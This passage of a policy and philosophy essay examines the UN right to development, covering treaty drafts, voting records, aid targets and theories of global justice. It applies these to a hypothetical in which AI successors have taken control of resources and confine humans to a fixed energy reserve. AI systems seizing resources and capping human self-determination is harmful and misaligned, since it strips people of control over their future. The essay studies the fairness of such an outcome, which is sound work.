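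Thomas Pogge, a German philosopher, argues that rich states are wronging poor people now by imposing rules that keep them poor when fairer rules are available. In one of his examples, a dictator who seizes power can sell the country's oil and borrow in its name, and later governments have to repay the loans. Lenders and oil buyers profit from this rule, which also makes coups more rewarding.

Developing countries make a similar but more general complaint. In the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), their foreign ministers object to "inequitable structures" in trade, finance, money and technology, which they say led to the group's founding and persist today. Foreign debt is part of the problem. China Daily's *UN calls for intl cooperation on right to development* (2026) reports that Claudia Fuentes Julio, a UN human rights official, said in October 2026 that 3.7 billion people live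 in countries where payments on foreign debt exceed spending on health or education. The figure measures the burden but doesn't establish who is to blame for it, since a government may have borrowed on fair terms and wasted the money.

The philosopher Mathias Risse, a critic of Pogge, points out that the poor have gained enormously under the existing global order by historical standards. According to allAfrica's *Right to Development* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly observed that since 1986 extreme poverty has fallen dramatically and people live longer. Pogge answers that the right comparison is with fairer rules that states could have adopted, not with the past. This seems correct, since a factory that puts a little less poison into a river each year is still poisoning it. But this comparison makes harm much harder to prove, because nobody has observed the fairer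 world. The humans in the fixed reserve would have the same difficulty, because they live better than anyone does today and to show harm would have to compare their lives with an arrangement that never existed.

In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance ought to do so, whether the victim lives next door or thousands of miles away. On this view, the richer country should help the cocoa growers' children because they are hungry and it can afford to, even if no one has wronged them.

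Developing countries tend to dislike this reasoning when it sounds like charity, partly because a donor acting from charity chooses the recipient, attaches conditions and may stop at any time. Uganda's delegate welcomed the draft covenant as a shift from charity to rights, according to a United Nations transcript of a 2026 session of the Expert Mechanism. South Africa, speaking partly for the African Group in 2024, described support for developing nations as a commitment to global justice, according to *Right to Development* (2024), a Global Policy UN Watch newsletter that excerpts UN speeches.

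Need also doesn't determine how much each rich state owes, so each can wait for the others to pay. On some accounts, including John Rawls's, the duty to assist ends once a society can run its own affairs. The economist Angus Deaton objects to large-scale aid, arguing that a government that relies on it depends less on its own taxpayers and has less reason to listen to them.

Mihir Kanade, who wrote the first version of the draft covenant, relies instead on what states have already signed. He told the General Assembly's Third Committee in 2024 that a state that treats cooperation as optional is disputing the UN Charter, and that one that rejects collective rights is disputing the first article of the two 1966 Covenants, under which all peoples freely pursue their development. The United States has ratified only one of the Covenants, but the article is the same in both.

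Kanade's argument gives good support to the duty not to obstruct, because a right to pursue development freely is mainly a right against interference. It gives much less support to a claim for help with the cocoa growers' factory, because the Charter's pledge to cooperate has bound UN members since 1945 without obliging any of them to pay a particular sum.

### What governments say they accept

The United States voted against the Third Committee's resolution on the right to development in November 2024. In a speech excerpted by Global Policy UN Watch, its delegate said the text raised development above human rights and appeared to protect states, which do not have human rights, instead of individuals. The delegate also said the right has no agreed international meaning and appears in none of the core UN human rights treaties. The right's absence from those treaties is a poor reason to oppose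 a treaty that would include it.

The United States now opposes much more than the right to development. In March 2025 it told the General Assembly that it rejected the Sustainable Development Goals, which it had accepted ten years earlier. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the United States opposed several of the texts that the Assembly's economic committee approved.

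The European Union accepts the right to development but has doubts about a binding treaty. In October 2024 it called the enjoyment of all human rights, "including the Right to Development", a precondition for sustainable development. A few weeks later Hungary, speaking for the EU, said that many questions remained about the substance and form of a binding instrument. It insisted that every individual is a rights holder and that governments may not use a lack of development as a pretext for neglecting human rights. It also pointed out that the EU and its members had given 95.9 billion euros in aid in 2023, or 42 per cent of the world total. The EU's 27 members did not all vote the same way when the resolution reached the full Assembly that December, since only 25 states voted against it.

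New Zealand, speaking also for Switzerland, fully supported the goal of realising the right to development but opposed a new binding instrument. It said that states are primarily responsible for realising the right for their own citizens. The Declaration on the Right to Development also gives states the primary responsibility, but for international conditions as well as national ones. If richer states stress only the duty to their own citizens, a poorer country that grows cocoa, for example, is left to pay for its own factory.

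Chile abstained because it thought the draft covenant had neither broad agreement that the world needs a treaty nor complete clarity about the content of the right. Chile gives little aid, so the cost of the duties is less likely to explain its doubts than those of the large donors.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states that Uganda currently chairs, is on the other side. On 23 September 2026, at the Assembly's meeting for the Declaration's fortieth anniversary, Uganda called on the Assembly to negotiate and adopt a binding covenant. Masaba (2026), in *At UN, Uganda pushes for binding covenant on right to development*, reports that the movement also asked for "profound reforms" of the international economic structure and financial system.

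Some of the movement's members want the money without conditions about rights. In 2024 Egypt said that lenders should not impose human rights conditions that keep developing countries from financing their priorities. It agreed that international finance needs reform, but not through "the mainstreaming of human rights per se". This gives some support to Western fears about how governments would use the right to development. Egypt's point is partly self-serving, but it also has merit, because cutting off a repressive government may force schools to close for the people it represses.

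China also wants a treaty. Zhang reports that at the September meeting its diplomat Sun Lei called for progress on a convention and opposed unilateral sanctions and additional tariffs. At an October event that China organised with the UN human rights office, Sun asked for a fairer international financial system and more technology transfer. "Without development, there would be no human rights to speak of", he said, according to China Daily, a state-owned newspaper. Taken literally, this puts development first, which the American delegate had complained about, and it is hard to reconcile with the Declaration's principle that all human rights are indivisible.

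China also presents itself as a giver. Sun said the country's Global Development Initiative had mobilised more than $23 billion and supported over 1,800 projects in more than 120 countries. But China speaks in these debates as a developing country, so it can ask richer states to accept duties while keeping its own contributions voluntary.

### Fifty fewer votes against

The General Assembly votes on the right to development almost every year. In its 2007–08 session, 54 states voted against resolution 62/161, which raised the prospect of a dedicated convention. A year later, resolution 63/178 was vaguer about the form a binding instrument might take, and only the Marshall Islands, Palau, Ukraine and the United States voted against it. Canada and Israel abstained.

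| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62/161 (2007–08 session) | 136 | 54 | 0 |
| 63/178 (December 2008) | 182 | 4 | 2 |
| 75/182 (2020) | 135 | 24 | 29 |
| 79/170 (December 2024) | 132 | 25 | 30 |
| 80/207 (December 2025) | 127 | 23 | 32 |

The two early votes that Mussi records were only about a year apart, so it is unlikely that the swing happened because states changed their minds about development itself. The resolutions differed in other ways too, but the softer language on a treaty probably explains most of the swing. About fifty states could accept a right to development as long as it did not clearly commit them to negotiate a convention.

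Support has since returned to about its earlier level, while many of the doubters now abstain. UN records show almost the same split on resolutions 75/182 and 79/170, four years apart. Slightly fewer states voted in favour in 2025, but this may not reflect lost support, because 182 states voted that year, compared with 187 in 2024. The 47-member Human Rights Council split similarly in October 2025, adopting resolution 60/7 by 28 votes to 14, with 5 abstentions.

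Other votes on 18 December 2025, the day the Assembly adopted resolution 80/207, help to show what the opponents dislike. According to the Swiss FDFA, the Assembly supported the right to food by 176 votes to 3 and international cooperation on human rights by 175 to 3. Switzerland voted for both, but against the resolutions on the right to development, a "democratic and equitable international order" (passed 119 to 55), and unilateral coercive measures such as sanctions (passed 122 to 56). Western governments will evidently endorse a social right and cooperation in general, but they resist texts about how powerful states should treat weaker ones.

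The Assembly usually adopts its annual resolution on the right to development in mid-December. It does not appear to have voted on a 2026 text by the anniversary on 4 December.

### Seven-tenths of one per cent

In 1970 the General Assembly asked every economically advanced country to do its best to give at least 0.7 per cent of its national income in official aid by the middle of the decade. The United States never accepted the target, and most of the countries that accepted it have never reached it.

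The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, made a preliminary estimate that its main group of donors gave $212 billion in aid in 2024, or 0.33 per cent of their combined national income. Reaching the UN target of 0.7 per cent would have taken about $450 billion. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met it. The OECD expected aid to fall by another 9 to 17 per cent in 2025, after the United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom announced cuts.

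Britain reached the 0.7 per cent aid target in 2013, and Parliament made it a legal duty two years later. The government still cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021, and in 2025 it announced a further cut, to 0.3 per cent by 2027. The law did not prevent this because a government that misses the target only has to explain itself to Parliament.

The UN aid target of 0.7 per cent of gross national income measures how much donors spend, not what the spending achieves. A donor can count some of the cost of housing refugees at home as aid, and money that reaches a poor country may be spent on a useless stadium. Still, a treaty that adopted the target would specify how much rich states owe, which critics say is unclear. Governments have had this figure for more than fifty years and have declined to make it binding.

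### Who wrote the draft covenant

In 1990, a UN consultation suggested a convention on the right to development, and the Non-Aligned Movement took up the idea at its Durban summit in 1998. The Human Rights Council did not ask its working group to consider a binding text until 2018. Five legal experts, from Belgium, India, Jamaica, the Philippines and Senegal, drafted the text, which governments discussed over several rounds of negotiation.

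Zamir Akram, the Pakistani diplomat who chaired the working group, says in the United Nations transcript that one group of states contributed only general statements, and that the EU did not send written comments until the last stage. Kanade explains in the same session that the experts accepted suggestions that strengthened the draft and rejected those that weakened it. This was a reasonable way to produce an ambitious text. But the countries with the most to give had little part in writing it, partly by their own choice, and they can now say that it does not reflect their views.

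Akram (2023) explains in *Draft international covenant on the right to development* that the experts disagreed about calling the text a covenant, but he wanted the title to put the right on the same footing as the rights in the 1966 Covenants.

### What the draft would require

Under Article 8, states must respect, protect and fulfil the right to development, the same three kinds of duty that a UN committee found in the right to food.

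Article 10 requires a state to respect the right by not impairing people's enjoyment of it or another state's ability to meet its own obligations. The richer country could not, for example, make the cocoa country cancel its factory as the price of a loan. Article 14 also treats coercing a state into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights as a violation. Article 10 does not mention people abroad, but Mussi notes that the official commentary applies it to any foreseeable harm a state can do outside its territory.

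Article 11 requires a state to protect the right by regulating others whose conduct could impair it. The duty covers anyone acting on the state's territory, its nationals, and businesses it is legally required to supervise, so it could matter for companies that develop AI. If a chocolate company from the richer country bribed officials to block the factory, its home government would have to act, even though the bribery took place abroad.

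Article 12 sets out the duty to fulfil, which requires states to progressively improve people's enjoyment of the right, on their own and through international assistance. Most of the article's detail concerns what a government does at home, such as giving everyone equal access to schools, water and jobs. The draft therefore extends the duties to respect and protect across borders more clearly than the duty to fulfil.

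Article 13 of the draft, on the duty to cooperate, covers help from other states. It lists many measures, including debt relief, fairer trade and a larger role for developing countries in international financial institutions.

| Possible duty | The Declaration, Articles 3 and 4 | The draft covenant |
|---|---|---|
| Not to obstruct | Implied by the duty to eliminate obstacles | Explicit: states must not impair the right or coerce other states |
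| Reform trade and finance rules | A duty to formulate development policies; a new economic order only as something states "should" promote | A duty to cooperate by promoting equitable trade, regulating financial markets and easing debt |
| Share technology | Not mentioned | Included, but on terms that both sides agree |
| Transfer resources | Not mentioned | States must "mobilize" resources and encourage aid; no amounts |

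Mussi finds that the draft, like the Declaration, imposes no explicit obligation to transfer or redistribute resources. One clause comes close by requiring states to take "deliberate, concrete and targeted steps" to mobilise the financial, technical and other resources that poorer states need to meet their obligations under the covenant. Her conclusion still holds because the clause does not specify who must pay. A rich state could claim to have taken such a step by holding a conference with private investors, even if it raised no money.

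Article 15 of the draft lists "historical injustices," along with conflicts and climate change, among several reasons why developing countries may need special measures. These might include special funds or better terms of trade, but they have to be "mutually agreed." A former colonial power would not be admitting a debt by signing. The draft also does not define a developing country, so it is unclear whether a state such as China would give or receive these measures.

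International organisations would have lighter duties than states. Article 9 would bar them from knowingly helping or forcing a state or another organisation to break its obligations, but it would not require them to fulfil the right themselves. This is a serious gap for a country whose budget depends on the terms of an International Monetary Fund loan.

Article 24 covers the principle of sustainable development, and Mussi says it would be the first provision in a human rights treaty to do so. States must ensure that their decisions and actions do not undermine the right to development of people living now or later. She criticises the draft for adding no concrete duties to repair environmental damage. But the article protects future generations from more than environmental harm. A government could also breach it by signing away their mineral wealth or agreeing to a permanent limit on their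 growth.

### Supervision without penalties

Two bodies would oversee the covenant. Under Article 26, the states that join would meet every year and periodically examine reports that governments submit voluntarily. Under Article 28, they would also set up a group of independent experts, which must work "in a non-adversarial and non-punitive manner".

People and peoples could ask these experts to comment when other states' failure to cooperate has harmed their right to development, an option the existing UN human rights committees do not offer. The rice farmers who had no court for their complaint about foreign subsidies could at least send it to the experts. According to the commentary that Mussi cites, the experts could even examine the conduct of states that have not joined the covenant. But they would not find anyone in violation or order a remedy. Mussi also doubts that people could tell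 how a failure to cooperate had affected them. The farmers would struggle to separate the effect of one country's subsidies from that of a good harvest elsewhere.

The drafters chose this mild approach because they wanted to avoid duplicating the work of other UN bodies and thought cooperation was a better model than complaints. The approach may also make the covenant easier to join. But a state that ignored the experts would suffer only some damage to its reputation, and Kenya's response to the Ogiek judgments suggests that even a binding court order may not be enough to make a state comply.

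In the United Nations transcript, Kanade stresses that the draft creates no new rights or obligations and contains no numerical targets. He means to reassure governments that they would be accepting only what international law already requires. If he is right, rich states have little reason to fear the covenant, but poor states would gain only clearer wording and a place to bring complaints, which is less than they hope for.

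### A treaty that the richer side need not sign

In October 2023 the Human Rights Council sent the draft treaty to the General Assembly through resolution 54/18. According to Uganda's draft of a later Council resolution, the Council did so for the Assembly's "consideration, negotiation and subsequent adoption". Pakistan hoped the Assembly would adopt the treaty during the session that began in September 2024, but it did not.

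Supporters disagree about what to do next. Akram wanted the Assembly to adopt the draft covenant as it stands for the fortieth anniversary, and warned that negotiation could delay it, dilute it or even derail the process. The Non-Aligned Movement's statement in September 2026 called for negotiation before adoption. Negotiation might bring in some Western states in exchange for weaker duties. If the Assembly adopted the present text, the duties would stay as they are, but most of the states that would have to pay for them would probably not join. The Assembly had not adopted the covenant by the anniversary.

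The General Assembly could adopt the treaty by majority vote at any time, and under Article 32 it would enter into force after 20 states had joined. The Non-Aligned Movement has six times that many members. But a treaty binds only the states that accept it. The 1990 convention on the rights of migrant workers, for example, has been in force since 2003, but its parties are mainly countries that migrants leave. Neither the United States nor any EU member has joined.

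A rich state would be bound only if it chose to join, and even then it would keep most of its freedom. Under Akram's draft, it could withdraw with one year's notice. If another state accused it of a breach, the dispute would go to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agreed.

Richer governments have voted for declarations and given hundreds of billions of dollars in aid, but they have been much less willing to accept a fixed amount, an outside judge or a commitment they cannot easily withdraw. This record is discouraging for claims that depend on the stronger party's consent.

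Richer states have sometimes accepted firmer obligations when they needed poorer states to cooperate. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, set up a fund through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' costs of giving up the chemicals that damage it. China and India had been unwilling to join without financial help, and the ozone layer could not recover if they kept expanding production of these chemicals. The richer countries have replenished the fund ever since.

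Ivory Coast and Ghana, which together grew about 60 per cent of the world's cocoa, also used this kind of leverage in 2019, when they announced that buyers would have to pay an extra $400 a tonne. The buyers agreed, although some later recovered part of the cost by paying smaller premiums for quality. Humans in the fixed reserve could not bargain this way if the AI systems needed nothing from them. They would have to rely on an agreement made while the AI systems still needed them, or on a duty that did not depend on the AI systems' consent.

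## Would a secure but fixed share of resources satisfy the right?

If humans negotiate a settlement while AI systems still need them, they could ask for a very large amount of energy, a percentage of whatever the AI economy uses, or a right to reopen the terms later. Whether each would satisfy the right to development depends on which of three standards in the Declaration humans apply.

### Improvement, opportunity and control

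"Constant improvement" of well-being is an absolute standard because people measure it against their own past. Equality of opportunity for development is a relative standard because it compares one nation's chances with another's. Self-determination concerns whether a people has control, regardless of how rich it becomes.

The fixed reserve could meet the standard of constant improvement for a surprisingly long time, since people can keep finding better uses for the same energy. The United Nations text requires national policies to "aim at" improvement, so a government that tries and fails has not necessarily breached the standard. The text also sets no rate of improvement, so any rise is enough, as with Sengupta's vector. Article 11 of the binding 1966 Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights likewise recognises a right to the "continuous improvement of living conditions" without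 setting a rate.

Suppose the reserve's energy can support some best possible life, and each year people close 1 per cent of the remaining gap to it. After a century they will have closed 63 per cent of the original gap, and after five centuries more than 99 per cent. Life would keep improving for ever, but from then on nobody would notice. A literal reading of "constant improvement" would allow this, but a more sensible reading is that people must still be able to make improvements that matter to them.

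The reserve, whatever its size, fails the standard of equality of opportunity because the AI systems can add to their supply and the humans cannot. It fails the standard of self-determination less completely, because the humans still run their own schools and councils.

Article 1 of the Declaration also calls peoples' sovereignty over "their natural wealth and resources" inalienable. A holder cannot give away an inalienable right, which matters because the humans in the story handed over ownership a little at a time. But the word "their" limits the claim, which applies much more clearly to the oil under a people's land than to the sunlight falling on Mercury. No people has ever owned Mercury, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim it.

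### The case for a limit

Many philosophers would say the humans in the reserve already have everything justice requires. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether some have more than others.

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) applied a similar idea to relations between countries. He thought well-governed peoples have a duty to help "burdened societies", which lack the political traditions, skills or technology they need to govern themselves decently. The duty ends when the society can manage its own affairs, even if it is still relatively poor. Rawls doubted that resources were usually the obstacle, pointing out that resource-poor Japan had done well while resource-rich Argentina had struggled.

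Rawls similarly argued that people must save for future generations until they have secured just institutions, after which they need only maintain their capital. The idea comes from John Stuart Mill, who did not think an economy had to grow forever and expected people to keep improving the "art of living" after growth stopped. Rawls concluded that once a society's institutions are just, it has no justifiable reason to ask for more than it needs to sustain them.

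Rawls supports the cut-off with two examples. In the first, two countries start out equally wealthy and populous. One chooses to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a slower, more pastoral life. Some decades later the industrial country is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be unacceptable to tax that country for the other's benefit, since both peoples chose freely. In the second, both countries have fast-growing populations and treat women justly. Women in one country come to have fewer children, and it grows richer. Women in the other freely keep to religious and social values that favour large families, and their country does not grow richer. Rawls again saw no reason for a tax.

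These examples are persuasive, but they fit the fixed reserve badly, because the pastoral country could have industrialised. The humans in the reserve resemble a third country that wants to industrialise but whose richer neighbour forbids it.

Rawls said that a people dissatisfied with its wealth can save more or borrow. Humans in the reserve could do a little of this. If the experiment in the story needs ten times their annual energy supply, they could run it after storing 5 per cent of the supply each year for 200 years, assuming no storage losses. But they could never invest their savings to increase the supply, as an industrialising country does, and they could repay a loan only by living on less.

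Rawls thought assistance should leave peoples able "to determine the path of their own future for themselves". A settlement that no later generation can reopen is hard to reconcile with that purpose. Although Rawls wrote about countries, not AI, his argument seems to justify refusing to give humans more energy, but not forbidding them to obtain more.

A different case for a limit rests on diminishing returns. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a state so rich that 0.1 per cent of its income would give everyone on Earth an excellent life. It would matter enormously that this state gave 0.1 per cent rather than nothing, but in an extreme case, giving 10 per cent instead might make little further difference. They think power has diminishing returns too, since most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a one-in-ten chance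 of controlling ten people's lives.

This is a good argument that a small share can satisfy most of what most people want, and the reserve leaves people in charge of their daily lives. The argument is weaker for aims that can never be fully satisfied. For example, someone who wants humanity to settle other planets may value the tenth city there as much as the first.

### Pogge and Beitz against the cut-off

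The cut-off seems odd given Rawls's earlier theory of justice within one society, which accepts inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, many commentators found it inconsistent to limit inequality within countries but not between them, since nobody chooses where to be born.

Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, accepts that a self-governing people should bear more of the consequences of its choices than outsiders do. But those consequences often fall on people who had no say in the choice, such as a child born in the pastoral country fifty years after its decision. Within a country, public schools and hospitals protect children from some of their parents' mistakes, and Pogge sees no reason why similar protections should not exist between countries. The third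 generation in the reserve is in the same position as that child, because it never agreed to the cap.

Pogge also argues that outsiders help to decide how much harm a bad choice does. A parent's unwise loan does far more damage where the law enforces debt bondage, because it can put a child to work at a loom for years. Similarly, the humans' decision to hand over their industry to AI systems deprived their descendants of every chance of growth only because of the rules the AI systems then made.

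Pogge's third objection is that a duty to secure "merely a fixed minimum" would keep poor countries above that minimum but would not stop rich countries from bargaining for increasingly unequal terms. He describes a world in which 15 per cent of people live in countries with an average income of $30,000 and the rest in countries averaging $1,200. The rich countries would control 82 per cent of world output and could use that advantage to get favourable terms on trade, patents and loans. They would then grow faster and have more bargaining power the next time.

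This objection applies only partly to the reserve, where the guarantee protects humans from any absolute loss. It does apply to everything outside the guarantee. If humans later wanted to buy a planet, they would be bargaining with AI successors whose economy had grown while the human economy had not.

Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, identifies a deeper disagreement, which is that Rawls treats societies as moral agents with interests of their own, while Beitz and other cosmopolitans start from individuals. Rawls accepted that, as a result, the Law of Peoples gives no reason to help the poorest people in a just society, even if they are worse off than the poorest in another just society.

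Starting from individuals does not always favour the humans who want to expand. If everyone in the reserve were content, a cosmopolitan would have no basis for complaint, and neither would someone who relied on a joint right.

Beitz's *Does global inequality matter?* (2001) also gives reasons to worry about global inequality that do not depend on valuing equality for its own sake, including material deprivation, humiliation, the loss of self-government and unfair political procedures. The reserve prevents deprivation, and some of its inhabitants may not feel humiliated. But all of them lose self-government and face unfair procedures, so even someone who agrees with Frankfurt that only having "enough" matters could object to how the AI systems set the limit.

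The two sides are closer than this suggests. Pogge told Rawls that the scheme he himself favored had a target and a cut-off, and Rawls replied that their principles could turn out much the same, depending on where each set the cut-off. In *Global justice without end?* (2005), the philosopher John Tasioulas accepts a cut-off but thinks Rawls set it too low. He would help a society until it respects everyone's right to an adequate standard of living. The reserve easily meets that standard, so raising the cut-off to match would not help its inhabitants.

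### May a protected people change?

In cases about indigenous peoples, courts have had to decide the related question of whether the law protects only their traditional way of life or also their freedom to change it.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, supports indigenous peoples' freedom to change. Under Article 23 they may set their own priorities and strategies when they exercise their right to development, and Article 11 covers "future manifestations of their cultures" as well as past ones. Like the 1986 Declaration, it is not a treaty.

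In *Länsman v. Finland* (1994), Sami reindeer herders complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about stone quarrying on a mountain in their grazing area. The Committee said the herders could still rely on their right to enjoy their culture even though they had adapted their methods with modern technology. It found no violation because the authorities had consulted them and the quarrying had been limited, but it warned that a large expansion might violate that right. The herders could modernise without losing their protection, but they did not gain any more pasture.

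Canadian judges have argued about "frozen" rights for decades. Canada's constitution has protected "existing" aboriginal rights since 1982. In 1990 the Supreme Court decided the case of Ronald Sparrow, a member of the Musqueam people in British Columbia who had used a longer fishing net than his licence allowed. The court refused to freeze his people's rights as the government had regulated them in 1982, and said that such rights must be able to evolve.

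Six years later the same court took a narrower approach. Dorothy Van der Peet, a member of the Stó:lō people, had sold ten salmon for $50. The majority held that an activity is an aboriginal right only if it belongs to a practice that was integral to the people's distinctive culture before Europeans arrived. Her people had traded fish, but the majority considered this trade incidental to their culture, so she lost. The majority allowed old practices to take modern forms, but Justice L'Heureux-Dubé objected in dissent that tying rights to the time before contact still froze them.

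Van der Peet's position is the closer parallel to the fixed reserve. A settlement could let humans keep doing, with better tools, whatever they did when the AI systems took over, but allow nothing new. This would protect humanity's existing way of life, but a people that may do only what it can prove its ancestors did has lost much of its control over its future.

But the Canadian cases also show a problem with an open-ended right. On the day it ruled against Van der Peet, the Supreme Court found in *R. v. Gladstone* that the Heiltsuk people did have a right to sell herring spawn commercially, because they had traded it by the tonne before contact. The Court then gave this right weaker priority than Sparrow's right to fish for food and ceremonies. At some point a community has enough fish to eat, so the government can serve it first and leave the rest for others. A right to sell has no such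 limit, and if it always came first, there might be no fish left for anyone else. A claim by humanity to ever more resources would face the same problem, at least if AI systems had interests that counted.

### One galaxy in four billion

Some people who write about advanced AI expect "permanent disempowerment", an outcome much like the fixed reserve. In one version of this forecast, from 2025, superintelligent AIs would keep humans alive and comfortable even if they cared about them only slightly, because doing so would take almost none of their resources. They would also have no use for human labour, so they would have no reason to mistreat people for profit the way factory farms mistreat animals. They could easily share technology, but any matter or energy they gave to humans would be unavailable for other uses.

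On this view, humans could live very well but could not become as capable as the AIs in charge. Someone who wanted to keep extending their mind with more computing power would eventually reach a limit, because a given amount of matter can perform only so much computation.

The forecast exposes a weakness in the idea of equal opportunity. Rawls used "fair equality of opportunity" to mean that people with the same talents and willingness to try should have the same chances. Applied literally, this would offer humans very little, since AI successors would have greater talents. But if a mind can gain talents by acquiring energy and computers, whoever fixes the supply of these also decides who can become talented.

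Critics doubt that such an arrangement would be stable, because AIs that valued humans a little less would take humans' share, and AIs that valued them a little more would share power. Other critics compare the sunlight the Earth needs to a few dollars of a billionaire's fortune, and note that billionaires do not give even that much to every stranger who could use it. Humans have let many species die out that they could have afforded to save. Defenders answer that people do pay to protect some endangered species, and that an entire civilisation is harder to overlook than one stranger.

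A third objection is that very intelligent beings might not want ever more resources. The usual reply is that those that did would soon outnumber the rest. All of these arguments are conjectures about minds that do not yet exist, and they affect how likely the reserve is but not whether it would be fair.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated in 2013 that sufficiently fast spacecraft could reach about 4 billion galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. If the AI successors gave humanity one galaxy like ours, it would contain at least 100 billion stars, or ten for each of the reserve's ten billion people, but it would be only 0.000000025 per cent of the reachable total. This share is more generous than anything a government has ever offered by the standard of improvement, but almost nothing by the standard of equal opportunity. Whether it satisfies self-determination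 depends on whether humans had a part in deciding it, regardless of its size.

### How long a large supply lasts

Steady growth in use quickly outgrows even an enormous fixed supply. A quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year reaches *k* times its starting level after ln *k* / ln 1.02 years. Humanity's energy use has grown at roughly that rate in recent decades. If that growth continued, energy use would match a supply 1,000 times its present level in about 349 years. A supply a million times present use would be enough for only twice as long, about 698 years.

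The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times the energy humans now use. If human energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would reach that level in about 460 years and match the output of every star in our galaxy in a little under 3,000 years. Nobody could grow that fast for that long, because light takes some 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The AI systems would therefore have to slow down as well, and humans could not reasonably demand 2 per cent growth for ever.

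People may not need a growing supply of resources to keep developing. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish outward growth, into space, from inward growth, such as better health, longer lives and deeper understanding. Inward growth can use very little extra energy. If people got 2 per cent more benefit from each unit of energy every year, their welfare could rise at the same rate with no increase in supply. Gains in some areas, such as lighting, have a physical limit, though nobody knows of a similar limit for friendship or mathematics. An old filament bulb gives about 15 lumens of light per watt and a good LED about 200, but no lamp can produce ordinary white light at much more than 350.

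Population growth would also reduce each person's portion of a fixed supply. If the reserve's population grew by only half a per cent a year, it would be 5.7 times as large after 349 years, and each portion would be less than a fifth of its original size. The humans would then have to limit births or accept smaller portions, a choice that Rawls's second country never faced because it could still expand its economy.

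### An amount, a percentage or a right to reopen

Suppose humans use 1 unit of energy today and receive a reserve of 1,000 units, one hundred-thousandth of what the AI economy uses. Human demand and the AI economy both grow by 2 per cent a year.

| | Today | After 349 years | After 698 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy humans want | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Supply under a fixed amount | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
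| Supply under a fixed percentage | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Energy the AI economy uses | 100 million | 100 billion | 100 trillion |

If humanity received a fixed amount of resources, people would not notice a limit for 349 years. After another 349 years, the supply would cover a thousandth of what they wanted, and humanity's share of the total would have fallen from one in a hundred thousand to one in a hundred billion.

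A fixed percentage would give humans a growing income as long as the AI economy keeps growing. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge (1994) proposed a similar arrangement for countries. Each people would control the resources in its territory but pay a tax on whatever it extracted, such as oil, and the money would go to the world's poor as an entitlement rather than charity. He compared humankind's claim to a minority stake in a company, which "confers no control but a share of the material benefits". His tax was meant to meet basic needs, not to make the poor richer indefinitely, but the model suits a settlement in which humans receive a percentage.

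The drawback of a fixed percentage is that humans would not control how fast their resources grow. If the AI economy grew by 1 per cent a year while human demand grew by 2 per cent, the percentage would fall short after about 700 years. If the AI systems decided to stop growing, human growth would stop as well. If their economy shrank, humans would lose energy that a fixed amount would have guaranteed. A constant percentage also preserves the existing gap, so it does not create equal opportunity.

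A right to renegotiate comes closest to self-determination. Humans could ask for more when they had a use for it, without having to predict what their descendants might want. Agreeing would also take a smaller share of the AI systems' energy as time went on. Doubling the original reserve would take a hundred-thousandth of their energy today, but only a hundred-millionth after 349 years. However, the AI systems could refuse every time, and if everything was open to renegotiation, humans could end up with less. They would need a guaranteed minimum and a dispute process that the AI systems did not control.

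Canada has tried a settlement of this kind. In 1850 the Anishinaabe peoples north of Lakes Huron and Superior gave up a vast territory in return for annual payments, which the Crown promised to increase if the land yielded enough revenue. The payments rose to $4 a person in 1875 and stayed there, while mining and logging companies made fortunes on the land. In 2023 the governments of Canada and Ontario agreed to pay the Lake Huron communities $10 billion for past losses, and in 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the Crown had broken its promise.

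## Can the right be carried over to humanity facing AI successors?

The Anishinaabe eventually won because the Crown had signed their treaty and obeyed its own courts. No treaty or court binds AI successors. If humanity is to hold the right to development against them, somebody has to explain who would owe the duties, why they would owe them, and what humans could do after a breach.

Existing work on AI and the right to development mostly concerns inequality among humans. The UN's Expert Mechanism has prepared a study on the subject. A panel in New York discussed a draft by the Mechanism's chair, Klentiana Mahmutaj, on 22 April 2026, according to AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI, Cultural Rights*. The UN Human Rights Council put the study on its agenda for 14 September. In a submission to the study, the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, warned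 that AI monopolies could keep these countries from shaping their own digital development.

In *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) give the examples of chatbots that work worse in Basque or Navajo than in English, and of software that calculates insulin doses from pictures of meals and is less accurate if its makers overlook customs such as fasting during Ramadan. They argue that nations should have equal opportunities to develop and use AI, and ask whether some models could become so essential that excluding people from them would violate human rights. They treat AI as a tool that companies and governments use well or badly. In the UN's anniversary debates of 2026, governments likewise spoke of AI as something that richer countries have and poorer ones lack.

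The 2017 paper *A New Human Rights Regime to Address Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to the fixed reserve. It describes an inversion of power between humans and their technologies and argues for human rights that guard against the power of AI itself. None of these works appears to go further and propose a right to development against AI successors.

### What AI successors might owe humans

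AI successors would need moral reasons to respect the right. In *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, Livingston and Risse (2019) ask what superintelligent machines and humans would owe each other, though they accept that experts dispute whether such machines are possible. They draw on the philosophers David Hume, Immanuel Kant, T. M. Scanlon and Thomas Hobbes, whose theories have very different implications for the fixed reserve.

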